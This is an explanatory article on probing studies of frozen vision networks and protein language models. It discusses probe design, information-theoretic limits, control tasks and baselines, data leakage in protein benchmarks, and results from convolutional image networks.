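# Probing studies of pretrained vision models and protein language models

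## What does a probe measure?

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on the internal activations of an already trained neural network, which stays unchanged. It tests whether some property of the input, such as the breed of a dog in a photograph or the local shape of a stretch of protein, can be read from those activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the first such studies to 2015, when researchers predicted grammatical properties from word representations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) extended the method to image networks, and *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) applied it to networks trained on protein sequences. Probes take little compute to train and their scores are easy to report, but the scores are harder to interpret.

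### Frozen networks and linear probes

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its training task well. A network is frozen when its weights are no longer changed. A given input then always produces the same vector of activations h at each layer, and that vector is the layer's representation of the input.

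A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant. For a property with several possible values, such as the class of an image, its prediction is

softmax(Wh + b)

where W holds one row of weights per class and b holds one constant per class. Wh + b is therefore a list of scores. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which yields positive numbers that sum to 1 and can serve as probabilities. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, the highest of six scores is 3.2 and the next is 1.2; softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.74 and 0.10. When the property is a number, such as a protein's melting temperature, the softmax drops out and Wh + b is itself the prediction.

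To train a probe, a researcher runs inputs with known labels through the frozen network and stores h for each one. An algorithm then searches for the W and b that minimise the prediction error on one part of the data. For classes, the usual error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigned to the correct class. The researcher uses a second part of the data, the validation set, to choose settings, and computes the final score on a third part, the test set, which played no role in the fitting. Because training a probe does not change the network, Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, since one can place many of them along the network without changing what they measure. Alain and Bengio also point out that fitting a linear classifier by cross-entropy is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

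The test set matters because a probe with millions of weights can fit its training labels even if they are random. Probes can get this large because the first layers of Inception v3, for example, an image network that Alain and Bengio probed, produce a few million activations per image. Researchers therefore shrink h before fitting, by taking a fixed random subset of activations or by averaging over positions. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) use what is now the usual procedure. They average the vectors of all image patches, rescale the features, fit a logistic regression (the statistical name for the linear probe above) and report test accuracy. They fitted nearly 90,000 probes this way on vision models alone.

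A common alternative to the linear probe is the nearest-neighbour probe, which has no weights to learn. It finds the training examples whose representations lie closest to that of the test example and predicts their majority class or average value. Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026), in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, fitted a ten-neighbour probe and a linear probe on every layer of 13 protein models. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) uses the method to track how proteins with similar measured values cluster across layers. A nearest-neighbour probe can detect curved or scattered groups that no flat boundary separates, but it weights all directions of the representation equally, so it can miss a property confined to a few of them.

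The other option is a small nonlinear probe, a network with one or two hidden layers. It can detect properties that a linear probe misses, but its success is harder to interpret, because the network may have encoded the property in a complicated form or the probe may have learned to compute it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), therefore recommends the simplest probe that works. Even a linear probe has some capacity to learn on its own, which researchers measure using control tasks with arbitrary labels.

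### Present is not the same as decodable

It is tempting to read a rising probe score as a sign that the network adds information about the property from layer to layer. It cannot do so. Each layer is a function of the one before, and a function's output can never contain more information about anything than its input did. The formal version is the data-processing inequality. If y is the property, x the input, and h₁ and h₂ two successive layers, then

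I(y; x) ≥ I(y; h₁) ≥ I(y; h₂)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, note that the layers of a network form exactly the kind of chain to which the inequality applies.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that if a language network gives different inputs different representations, one can in principle recover the sentence from its representation. The representation then contains exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text. In practice, networks almost always meet this condition. The same reasoning applies to images and proteins, so if a probe tests only whether information is present in a representation, we know the answer before running it.

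The layers of a network change how easy the information is to read, and two binary inputs are enough to show this. Call the inputs a and b, and let the label be 1 when exactly one of them is on. The inputs determine the label completely, yet no linear probe on a and b gets more than three of the four cases right. Suppose a score w₁a + w₂b + c were positive for (1,0) and (0,1) and not positive for (0,0) and (1,1). The first two scores would then have a positive sum and the other two a sum of zero or less, which is impossible because both sums equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c. The score a + b − 0.5 gets three cases right and fails only on (1,1). Jurafsky and Martin credit the original proof to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, in 1969.

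Suppose the next layer copies a and b and adds one hidden unit, h = max(0, a + b − 1), which is on only when a and b are both on.

| a | b | label | h | a + b − 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The weighted sum a + b − 2h equals the label in every row, so a linear probe on this layer is always right. But h depends only on a and b, so it adds no information.

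A later layer can lose information even as the property becomes easier to read. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin work through, the hidden layer has two units, max(0, a + b) and max(0, a + b − 1), and does not pass on the inputs. It maps (0,1) and (1,0) to the same point, so its output doesn't show which of the two inputs was on. If the four cases are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits and the hidden layer only 1.5. The hidden layer still carries the one bit that makes up the label, and a linear probe can read it.

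The choice of probe determines whether the scores show any of this. A small nonlinear probe can compute h itself, so it gets every case right on the raw inputs as well as on the later layer. Its scores would therefore not show that the network had computed anything.

A property is present in a representation if the two share any mutual information. It is decodable if a specified kind of probe can predict it on inputs that the probe was not trained on. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) formalized decodability in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They fix a family V of allowed predictors and define usable information as the drop in the best achievable prediction loss when those predictors are given the representation. This equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, but if V is restricted, processing can create usable information. Their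 example is an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain text but which a reader with limited computing power can use only after decryption. For linear predictors with Gaussian noise, usable information equals the share of variance explained times the variance of the property. By that measure, a and b in the example above contain no usable information about the label, and the layer with h contains all of it.

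Limited data has a similar effect. Turgeman and Tirer study two classes of points, each scattered around its own centre, and a classifier that estimates the centres from examples. They prove that for any finite number of examples, some way of processing the data before classification improves accuracy. With ten examples per class and a moderate separation between the classes (a signal-to-noise ratio of 1), their formula gives an error of about 45% in 1,000 dimensions. Projecting the points onto 100 well-chosen dimensions reduces this to about 35%; the best possible classifier has an error of 16%. A probe trained on a few hundred proteins can therefore do better on a later layer just because that layer has less irrelevant variation. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information in a way that depends on how much data is available, and that quantity need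 not obey the data-processing inequality either.

Researchers still disagree about which probe to use. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most accurate one available, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of mutual information. That is correct if the goal is to estimate mutual information. But their own theorem implies that mutual information hardly varies between layers, and most probing studies aim to compare layers or networks. A restricted probe is better for these comparisons, provided that researchers describe the result as, for example, "linearly decodable at layer 12" rather than "encoded".

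The inequality holds for a whole layer, but probes often receive only part of one, such as the vector at a single position or an average over positions. A network can move information between positions, so the vector for one residue of a protein may well contain more information about its neighbours at a later layer than at an earlier one.

### Three kinds of network

Convolutional networks dominated image recognition in the 2010s. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, applying the same filters at every position, and outputs one grid, called a channel, per filter. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels and produces a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 channels at its last convolutional stage. Averaging each channel over the grid gives 2,048 numbers as input for a probe. Early filters respond to edges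 and deeper ones to increasingly complex patterns, as Barez and colleagues recount in their history of the field. These networks are usually pretrained to name the object in a labelled photograph.

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention heads mix information between patches. For each patch, a head assigns weights to all patches, which set how much each one contributes to the result. A small feedforward network then processes each patch's vector separately. Both steps add their output to the running vector, known as the residual stream, which most probes take as input. Vision transformers differ mainly in their pretraining. In the comparison by Odonnat and colleagues, the ViT models were pretrained on labelled images, DINOv2 and DINOv3 without labels, and AIMv2 by predicting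 the next element of a sequence.

Protein language models are transformers too, but they take a protein's sequence as input and represent each amino acid as a vector. Some, such as the ESM-2 family, learn to fill in hidden amino acids from the sequence on both sides. Others, such as ProGen2, learn to predict the next amino acid from those before it. Neither objective involves a protein's shape or function. A probe that predicts a property of one amino acid receives that amino acid's vector, while a probe that predicts a property of the whole protein usually receives the average of the vectors along the chain. Joeres and colleagues observe that most of these models never performed this averaging in training.

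### Protein structure in brief

Proteins are chains built from 20 common amino acids, and each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape. Secondary structure is the local part of that shape, mainly helices and strands. Contacts describe the overall fold. Two residues are in contact if they lie within 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of each other but are far apart in the sequence. Vig and colleagues require a separation of at least six positions. Many later studies count only long-range pairs, which are at least 24 positions apart. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also scores short-range pairs (6 to 11) and medium-range pairs (12 to 23).

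Evolution leaves traces of these contacts. A multiple sequence alignment lines up related proteins from many species so that each row is a protein and each column holds corresponding positions, with gaps for missing residues. If residues 30 and 75 touch, a mutation at one often survives only with a compensating mutation at the other, so the two columns change together, which is called coevolution. Some protein models take a whole alignment as input. Those that read a single sequence have to learn such patterns during training and store them in their weights, as *Evolution-Aware MSA Reasoning for Subsampling via Factor Graphs* (2026) explains. Vig and colleagues suggest that they might do so because residues in contact constrain each other, so one helps to predict the other when it is hidden.

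### The scores

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. It is misleading when one class is rare. In Vig and colleagues' data, only 4.8% of positions are binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules. A probe that classifies every position as a non-binding site would be 95.2% accurate. Joeres and colleagues therefore report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing, regardless of class sizes.

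For numerical properties, the Pearson correlation measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. Errors of scale don't affect it, so predictions that are all double the true values still have a correlation of 1. These errors do lower R², the share of variance explained. R² equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean. Always predicting the mean gives 0, and a probe that does worse on new data gets a negative value.

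Contacts are scored separately because few pairs touch, only 1.3% of all pairs in Vig and colleagues' data. The probe ranks all eligible pairs by predicted probability, and contact precision is the fraction of the top-ranked pairs that are real contacts. The number of pairs counted depends on the protein's length L, and is usually L, L/2 or L/5. A protein of 200 residues has 15,576 long-range pairs, but precision at L/2 covers only the top 100. Shorter lists give higher scores because they keep only the most confident predictions. *ProtLingo* (2026) reports 0.485 at L, 0.657 at L/2 and 0.816 at L/5 for the same model. Two contact scores are comparable only if they use the same list length and minimum separation.

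## What must a probe's score be compared with?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe to read the part of speech of English words from ELMo, a 2018 language network. The probe was right 97.2% of the time, but a linear probe on a version of ELMo with random weights in its upper layers was right 96.3% of the time. The 97.2% alone is therefore not evidence that the upper layers learned anything about grammar.

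### Chance and raw input

A probe should at least beat a classifier that ignores its input. With K equally common classes, random guessing is right 1/K of the time. When some classes are more common than others, always giving the most common answer does better than guessing, so a probe has to beat that score. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, report both scores for several tasks used to probe the language model GPT-2. In one task, which is to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, guessing gets 50% and always giving the most common answer gets 78.3%. A linear probe on GPT-2 gets 81.2%, which is far above guessing but only about 3 points above always giving the most common answer.

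A probe on the raw input measures how easy the property was to read before the network processed it. For images, the raw input is the pixel values. For proteins, it is usually a one-hot coding, which turns each residue into 20 numbers, with a 1 in the place of its amino acid and 0 everywhere else. These vectors can be concatenated or averaged to represent a whole protein, but the average keeps only the proportions of the 20 amino acids, not their order. *Random Embeddings and Linear Regression Can Predict Protein Function* (Lu, Lu and Moses, 2021) concatenates them and suggests that an earlier benchmark got poor one-hot results because it averaged. A network that beats only the averaged version may have preserved the order of the residues and little else.

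One-hot coding has another weakness as a baseline when the probe predicts a property of a single residue. The code for a residue contains nothing about its neighbours, whereas the network's vector draws on the whole chain. A network could therefore beat the baseline just by mixing in information from the neighbours, even if it had learned nothing in training.

### Untrained networks

A probe's score should be compared with an untrained baseline, which is the score of the same probe on the same architecture with random weights. This baseline includes whatever the architecture provides without training, and it is often surprisingly high.

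One is that random layers make some properties easier to read. In the earlier example with two binary inputs, almost any random rectified unit that is on for some of the four cases and off for others would serve as well as the hidden unit h. Lu and colleagues cite a general result, Cover's theorem of 1965, that randomly projecting points into more dimensions makes them more likely to be linearly separable. They also measured the effect by using the outputs of a small random network to predict which wavelength of light each of 798 rhodopsins (light-sensitive proteins) absorbs best. The Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true values, was −0.02 with 2 output dimensions and 0.58 with 2,048. An untrained baseline should therefore have as many dimensions as the trained network. Alain and Bengio had seen random layers help in the same way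 with images of handwritten digits.

The other reason is that a random network still maps similar inputs to similar outputs. Related proteins have similar sequences and often similar functions. In *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation*, Hallee, Rafailidis and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a random transformer's score as a measure of what sequence similarity alone can predict.

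Studies randomise their baseline networks in different ways. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan reset all of GPT-2's weights, and their linear probe for part of speech then got only 38.8%. Much of the gap between that and Hewitt and Liang's 96.3% probably comes from the trained word vectors, though the networks and data also differ. In *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) use a third baseline for protein models, randomly shuffling the trained weights. This preserves the typical size of the weights, so a pretrained network that beats this baseline has benefited from more than their scale.

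### Control tasks

Unlike an untrained baseline, Hewitt and Liang's control tasks keep the trained network and change the labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn according to the tag frequencies in the real data, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. Since the tags are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

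An invented example shows why the more accurate probe can be the worse one. Suppose a text has 100 words to label as noun or verb. Eighty are words like "teacher" that always have the same tag, and twenty are words like "walk" that are nouns half the time. Probe A memorises one tag per word, so it gets the 80 fixed words and half of the other 20 right, for an accuracy of 90%. Probe B cannot identify words and uses only a signal that the network computes from the context, which is right 88% of the time. Both probes are then retrained on tags chosen by coin flip for each distinct word. Probe A memorises the new tags and gets 100%, while probe B gets about 50% because the context signal has no relation to a coin flip. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones, so it is 90 − 100 = −10 for probe A and 88 − 50 = 38 for probe B. Probe A is more accurate,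 but only probe B's score is evidence that the network represents parts of speech.

Real probes fall between these extremes. Hewitt and Liang got the following results on ELMo's first layer, with 45 possible tags:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

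The large nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the arbitrary one, so its small advantage may well come from memorising. Its mistakes are consistent with this. It often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plurals, apparently because it combined two separate cues, "name" and "ends in -s", into a rule of its own. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

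Low selectivity does not prove that a nonlinear probe is the wrong choice. Hewitt and Liang also had probes predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A nonlinear probe scored 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for the simplest probe, and nonlinear probes stayed ahead or close even after tuning for selectivity. Hewitt and Liang conclude that ELMo contains some information about sentence structure that the simplest probe cannot use.

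### Controls for proteins and images

The method works for English because a text contains thousands of distinct words, and memorising a random tag for each takes a lot of capacity. Proteins have only twenty types of residue. Applied directly to proteins, the method would give each amino acid a random label, and a linear probe could learn these labels from a one-hot code with one weight per amino acid and class. Protein language models learn to predict amino acids, so a residue's identity is probably easy to read from their layers too. Nearly every probe would score close to 100% on this control, and selectivity would just be the real accuracy minus a constant.

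Longer units would make the control harder. One could draw a random label for each of the 8,000 possible runs of three residues and assign it to the middle residue. There are 160,000 possible runs of four, so many runs in the test set might never occur in training, and no probe could predict their labels better than chance. For properties of whole proteins, a natural unit is the family of related proteins. If every family gets a random label and has members in both the training and the test set, a high control score means the probe can recognise families. It could then predict melting temperatures, for example, by memorising which families are stable, even if the network represents nothing about stability.

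Images have no repeated units that can be given random labels as words can, since two photographs hardly ever share an identical patch. A control task could instead give a random label to each of a thousand object classes. But a network pretrained to name those classes already separates them, so a high control score would reflect the network and not the probe. Clustering patches by appearance would avoid the class labels, but the result would depend on the clustering.

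A simpler control needs no units. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) shuffles the representations, so that each label is paired with the representation of another input chosen at random. This breaks every link between labels and representations, so on new inputs the probe can do no better than reproduce the label frequencies. Shuffling is easy to apply to images and proteins and gives a reliable chance level. However, it cannot show whether a probe succeeds by recognising words or protein families, because it also destroys those regularities.

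The control score depends on the network as well as the probe, and this is a problem in language as it is with object classes. When Li, Cotterell and Sachan replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, control accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for a nonlinear probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear one.

In the same study, which probe looked best depended on which of the two kinds of baseline was used. Li, Cotterell and Sachan had developed an alternative to ordinary probes, in which trainable vectors are placed before the sentence and GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three, 19.8 points, compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the random GPT-2 it got only 13.1% on real parts of speech, barely more than the 12.6% for always giving the most common tag. The linear probe got 38.8%, so by this test it learned far more by itself than the new method,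 which learned the least.

Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge this and use selectivity to compare layers. A linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe there has to rely more on grammatical information. The probe is only slightly more accurate on the second layer than on the version with random weights, but its selectivity on that version is only 20.6. Researchers who report selectivity should also report accuracy on both the real task and the control task, since a change in either can change selectivity.

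### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that accounts for the effort needed to train a probe to predict the labels. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations of n inputs, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, an ideal code can send that label in −log₂ p bits, so better predictions shorten the message. But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the message needs extra bits to make up for it.

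In the online code, it does so by sending the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without any prediction, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the second. They then retrain on both blocks to encode the third, and so on. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − [log₂ p₁(Y₂ | X₂) + log₂ p₂(Y₃ | X₃) + … + log₂ pₛ₋₁(Yₛ | Xₛ)]

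where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the representations and labels in block i, s is the number of blocks, and pᵢ is the probability given by a probe trained on the first i blocks. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount at each step.

Suppose 800 two-class labels are sent in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400, and the first block takes 100 bits. On one representation the probe learns quickly, and the later blocks take 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 bits per label, for a total of 100 + 30 + 40 + 80 = 250 bits. On another it learns slowly, and they take 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 bits per label, for a total of 100 + 90 + 120 + 80 = 390 bits. Both probes need 0.2 bits per label by the last block, so their final accuracies could be identical. The second code is longer because the probe needed more examples to reach that level.

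Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word vectors. Part-of-speech probes were 97.8% accurate on ELMo and 95.7% accurate on the random version, and the codes took 192 and 294 kilobits. The random version's code was about 50% longer, but its error rate was also about twice as high (4.3% against 2.2%). Control tasks, which replace the real tags with random ones, show the advantage of code length more clearly. On ELMo's word vectors alone, a nonlinear probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), yet the random tags took 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. Changing the size of the probe or the random seed could reverse a ranking based on accuracy, but left the code lengths in the same order.

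Description length can give conflicting results depending on the code used. Voita and Titov tried a second code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, this code was slightly longer for the second layer of trained ELMo (56.8 kilobits) than for the random one (54.3), whereas the online code was shorter for the trained layer (55 kilobits against 65). Description length also grows with the number of labels, so it can be compared only within the same dataset.

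### What pretraining adds for proteins

Lu and colleagues made the strongest case that pretraining might add little. They compared three pretrained protein networks with copies that had random weights, fitting linear regressions on each network's averaged vectors to predict measured properties in 14 tasks. The random copies came close to the pretrained networks on six datasets of mutated proteins and two splits of a fluorescence dataset. One-hot coding beat every pretrained network in two further sets of fluorescence tests, which measured extrapolation to new kinds of mutant.

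Most of these tasks compare variants of a single protein that differ by a few mutations. One-hot coding directly records the relevant information, which is which position changed and to what, while averaging vectors over a few hundred residues nearly erases it. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using averaged vectors for this type of task than against pretraining in general.

Li, Amini and colleagues tested both types of task, using linear models on frozen networks. The table below shows their results for ESM-1b, a protein language model with 650 million weights. The first two rows are accuracies, and the others are rank correlations.

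| Task | Pretrained | Random weights | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure (helix, strand or other) | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Location in the cell (10 classes) | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Melting temperature | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Binding of GB1 mutants, random split | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Binding of GB1 mutants, more mutations in the test set | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The first three tasks cover proteins from many families, and pretrained networks score much higher than random ones on them. The GB1 task covers a single small protein domain with up to four mutations. Pretraining helps only slightly here when the test mutants resemble the training mutants. The gain disappears when the probe trains on 381 mutants with one or two mutations and is tested on those with three or four. Pretrained networks also did not score significantly higher than random ones on a similar task, where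 the probe trained on single mutants of a virus shell and was tested on multiple mutants.

Later studies also found that pretrained models outperform controls. Hallee and colleagues fitted linear probes to nine families of protein models, and all the pretrained models scored much higher than random vectors and an ESM2 with random weights. The random ESM2 has 35 million weights, fewer than most of the models it was compared with, and a larger one might have scored somewhat better, given the effect of dimension that Lu and colleagues measured. *Leveraging Protein Language Model Embeddings for Catalytic Turnover Prediction of Adenylate Kinase* (2025) tests a stronger version of raw input. It gives each amino acid a vector whose distances to the others match BLOSUM62, a standard table of how readily amino acids replace each other in evolution. Vectors from the protein model Ankh predicted an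 enzyme's speed across species better than either these vectors or random ones.

In *ProtModernBERT*, Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues (2026) trained whole networks on each task instead of probing frozen ones. They started from either pretrained or random weights, so their results show how much pretraining adds to what a network can learn from the labels. They report macro-F1, which averages a score over the classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. For a version of ESM2 with 150 million weights, pretraining raised macro-F1 from 0.40 to 0.66 for location in the cell and from 0.32 to 0.53 for secondary structure with eight classes. For predicting disordered residues, which have no fixed shape, it rose only from 0.71 to 0.72 on the same set of test proteins. Disorder seems to depend mostly on the local sequence, so a network can learn to predict it from the labels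 alone.

Pretraining thus clearly helps with properties that vary across diverse proteins, and the evidence is strongest for secondary structure. The evidence is much weaker for ranking the mutants of one protein from a few hundred measurements. But if the pretraining data contained close relatives of the test proteins, only the pretrained network could have learned from them, and the resulting gain over an untrained baseline would look like a benefit of pretraining in all these comparisons.

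### Leakage

Related proteins descend from a common ancestor and usually share much of their sequence, shape and function. If a researcher splits a protein dataset at random, many test proteins will have a close relative in the training set, and a probe can score well by copying the relative's label. Researchers usually address this by clustering proteins by sequence similarity and putting each cluster entirely on one side of the split. Image datasets have the same problem when they contain near-duplicates or neighbouring frames of a video.

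Clustering the labelled data does not remove overlap between the test proteins and the pretraining data. *Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* (2025) notes that researchers usually disregard this overlap because the pretraining data contain sequences but no labels. In *Beware of Data Leakage from Protein LLM Pretraining*, Hermann, Fiedler and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is safe for predicting melting temperature. They compared the usual split with a pretraining-aware one, which also keeps the test proteins dissimilar from the pretraining data. The usual split distorted measured performance by an average of 11.1%, and the effect was consistent across their experiments. That is too small to explain the gap between 0.58 and 0.32 in the table above, but larger than many differences between competing models.

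*Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* supports their conclusion with a controlled experiment. The researchers built training, validation and test sets with no detectable relationship between them, and used these for both pretraining and testing. They then varied only how much the pretraining data overlapped with the test set. More overlap made the models substantially better at finding known domains (recurring structural units) in the test proteins but hardly changed their performance on the validation set, so the models had improved only on the proteins they had seen.

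*Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* removed every protein with more than 30% similarity to a test protein from its own training set and saw no sign of leakage. How much leakage affects a score probably depends on the task and on how many test proteins have close relatives in the data. The method used to find those relatives also matters. *LEMON-ZEST* (2026) found no identical sequences between its fine-tuning data and its benchmarks, but about 10% of the benchmark domains shared at least 70% of their sequence with a training example, and about 2.5% shared at least 90%. The paper attributes this overlap to the natural redundancy of proteins and concludes that its model does not rely on memorisation. A score that excluded the 10% of domains with close matches would be more convincing.

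Even a strict limit on sequence similarity can miss relatives, because two proteins may have the same shape and function even when their sequences have diverged. *Structure-based and leakage-free data splits for rigorous protein function evaluation* (Rochereau, AlQuraishi and colleagues) therefore proposes splitting by structure. For predicting how proteins bind to each other, *Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* (Bushuiev, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2024) found that splits by sequence leak, and recommends comparing the three-dimensional surfaces where the proteins meet. For predicting which proteins interact, *A flaw in using pre-trained pLLMs in protein-protein interaction inference models* (Szymborski and Emad) traced further leakage to the pretrained networks themselves.

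## What do probes find in convolutional networks?

Most probing of convolutional networks dates from 2016 to 2021. The networks themselves, such as AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, date from 2012 to 2015, and most were trained to classify the objects in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers have since retested some of the findings on other networks, but other findings are still based on one or two architectures.

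### The classes a network was trained on

Alain and Bengio trained linear probes to predict an image's class from each layer of a network trained on the same classification task. Their main example was ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks. Each block computes a correction r(x) to its input x and outputs x + r(x). Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over its spatial positions, fitted one probe per block and measured the error on held-out ImageNet images. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give an error of 99.9%.

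| Blocks | Channels | Probe error after each block |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 0.99 |
| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The error rises only once, from 0.76 to 0.77, at a point where the grid shrinks and the number of channels doubles.

Part of the fall in error probably comes from how the representations were averaged. A probe on the last block receives eight times as many numbers as one on the first. If the input image was averaged in the same way, the probe on the image received only three numbers, the mean amounts of red, green and blue, so its error of 0.99 is a very weak baseline. But the number of channels stays the same from block 8 to block 13, and the error still falls from 0.77 to 0.51, so the network's processing must account for that part of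 the fall.

For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio instead gave each probe a fixed random subset of 1,000 activations. This treats layers unequally too, because it covers about a quarter of the activations in the layers that had only about 4,000, but about one in 400 in a layer that had 426,320. They found no fair solution, but 13 of the 17 probes were on layers with more than 100,000 activations, which makes most of the comparisons reasonable. They advised against learning a projection to fewer dimensions, because the projection matrix can take up more storage than the probe. After two weeks of training, the probes' error again fell almost steadily with depth. At the start of training it had been about 100% at every layer, so the probes could not identify the classes from random layers alone.

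Alain and Bengio got a different result on handwritten digits, using a small network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones (in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer). Even before training, the probe's error was 8% on the raw images but only 2% on the later layers, with the largest drop at the first rectified linear units. A low probe error on such an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything.

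The ResNet-50 curve is expected to end low, because the network's own output layer is, like the probe, a linear classifier on the averaged channels of the last block. Training minimises that layer's error, which makes the last block's representation linearly separable by class. The steady fall is less obvious, because the training objective does not reward accurate linear classification from an intermediate block such as block 8. Alain and Bengio found it surprising and left the cause open. One plausible reason is that each block only adds a correction to its input, so the network has to spread the computation over many blocks.

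When a probe is trained on the same labels as the network, steady improvement from layer to layer mostly confirms that the network has learned its task. A run of layers with no improvement is more informative. Alain and Bengio showed this with a network of 128 fully connected layers, which they had deliberately made far too deep, and added a connection that carried the input past the first half. With this shortcut the network learned to classify digits, so the fault did not show in its training error. Probes showed that no useful signal passed through the first half, even though its weights were not zero.

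Alain and Bengio also used probes to follow Inception v3 during training. This network has an auxiliary branch, a second classifier that splits off partway through and helps train the layers before it. They wanted to know whether the branch learns faster than the main output. Its probe error was only slightly lower early in training.

### Object position, size and pose

Researchers can learn more from a probe when its labels differ from the training labels. Slides from a Stanford course on neural networks present a result by Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo (2016) in which estimates of an object's horizontal position based on a network became more accurate as the network learned to categorise objects. One might not expect this, because an object classifier should give the same answer whether a dog stands on the left or the right of a photograph, and so could discard the dog's position. Hong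 and colleagues were studying the ventral stream, the series of brain areas with which primates recognise objects, and reported that information about position, size and pose becomes more explicit along it. They called these properties category-orthogonal because they can vary independently of the category.

A network can represent position even when its answers don't depend on it. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, c and p, where c is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and p is the animal's horizontal position. An output layer that reads only c gives the same answer wherever the animal stands, while a probe that reads only p recovers the position exactly. *Manifold geometry underlies a unified code for category and category-independent features* finds that convolutional networks can develop a joint code for both types of property, and derives the geometric conditions under which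 a regression can read the category-independent features. It also finds that using only some of a network's units, or only a few categories, affects how well such a regression appears to work. Results from random subsets of activations, like those used on Inception v3, therefore call for some caution.

These results don't explain why training a network to classify objects makes their positions easier to decode. One possible reason is that the network has to separate objects from their backgrounds to recognise them. If a channel responds to an object but not to the background, the location of its strongest response gives the object's position.

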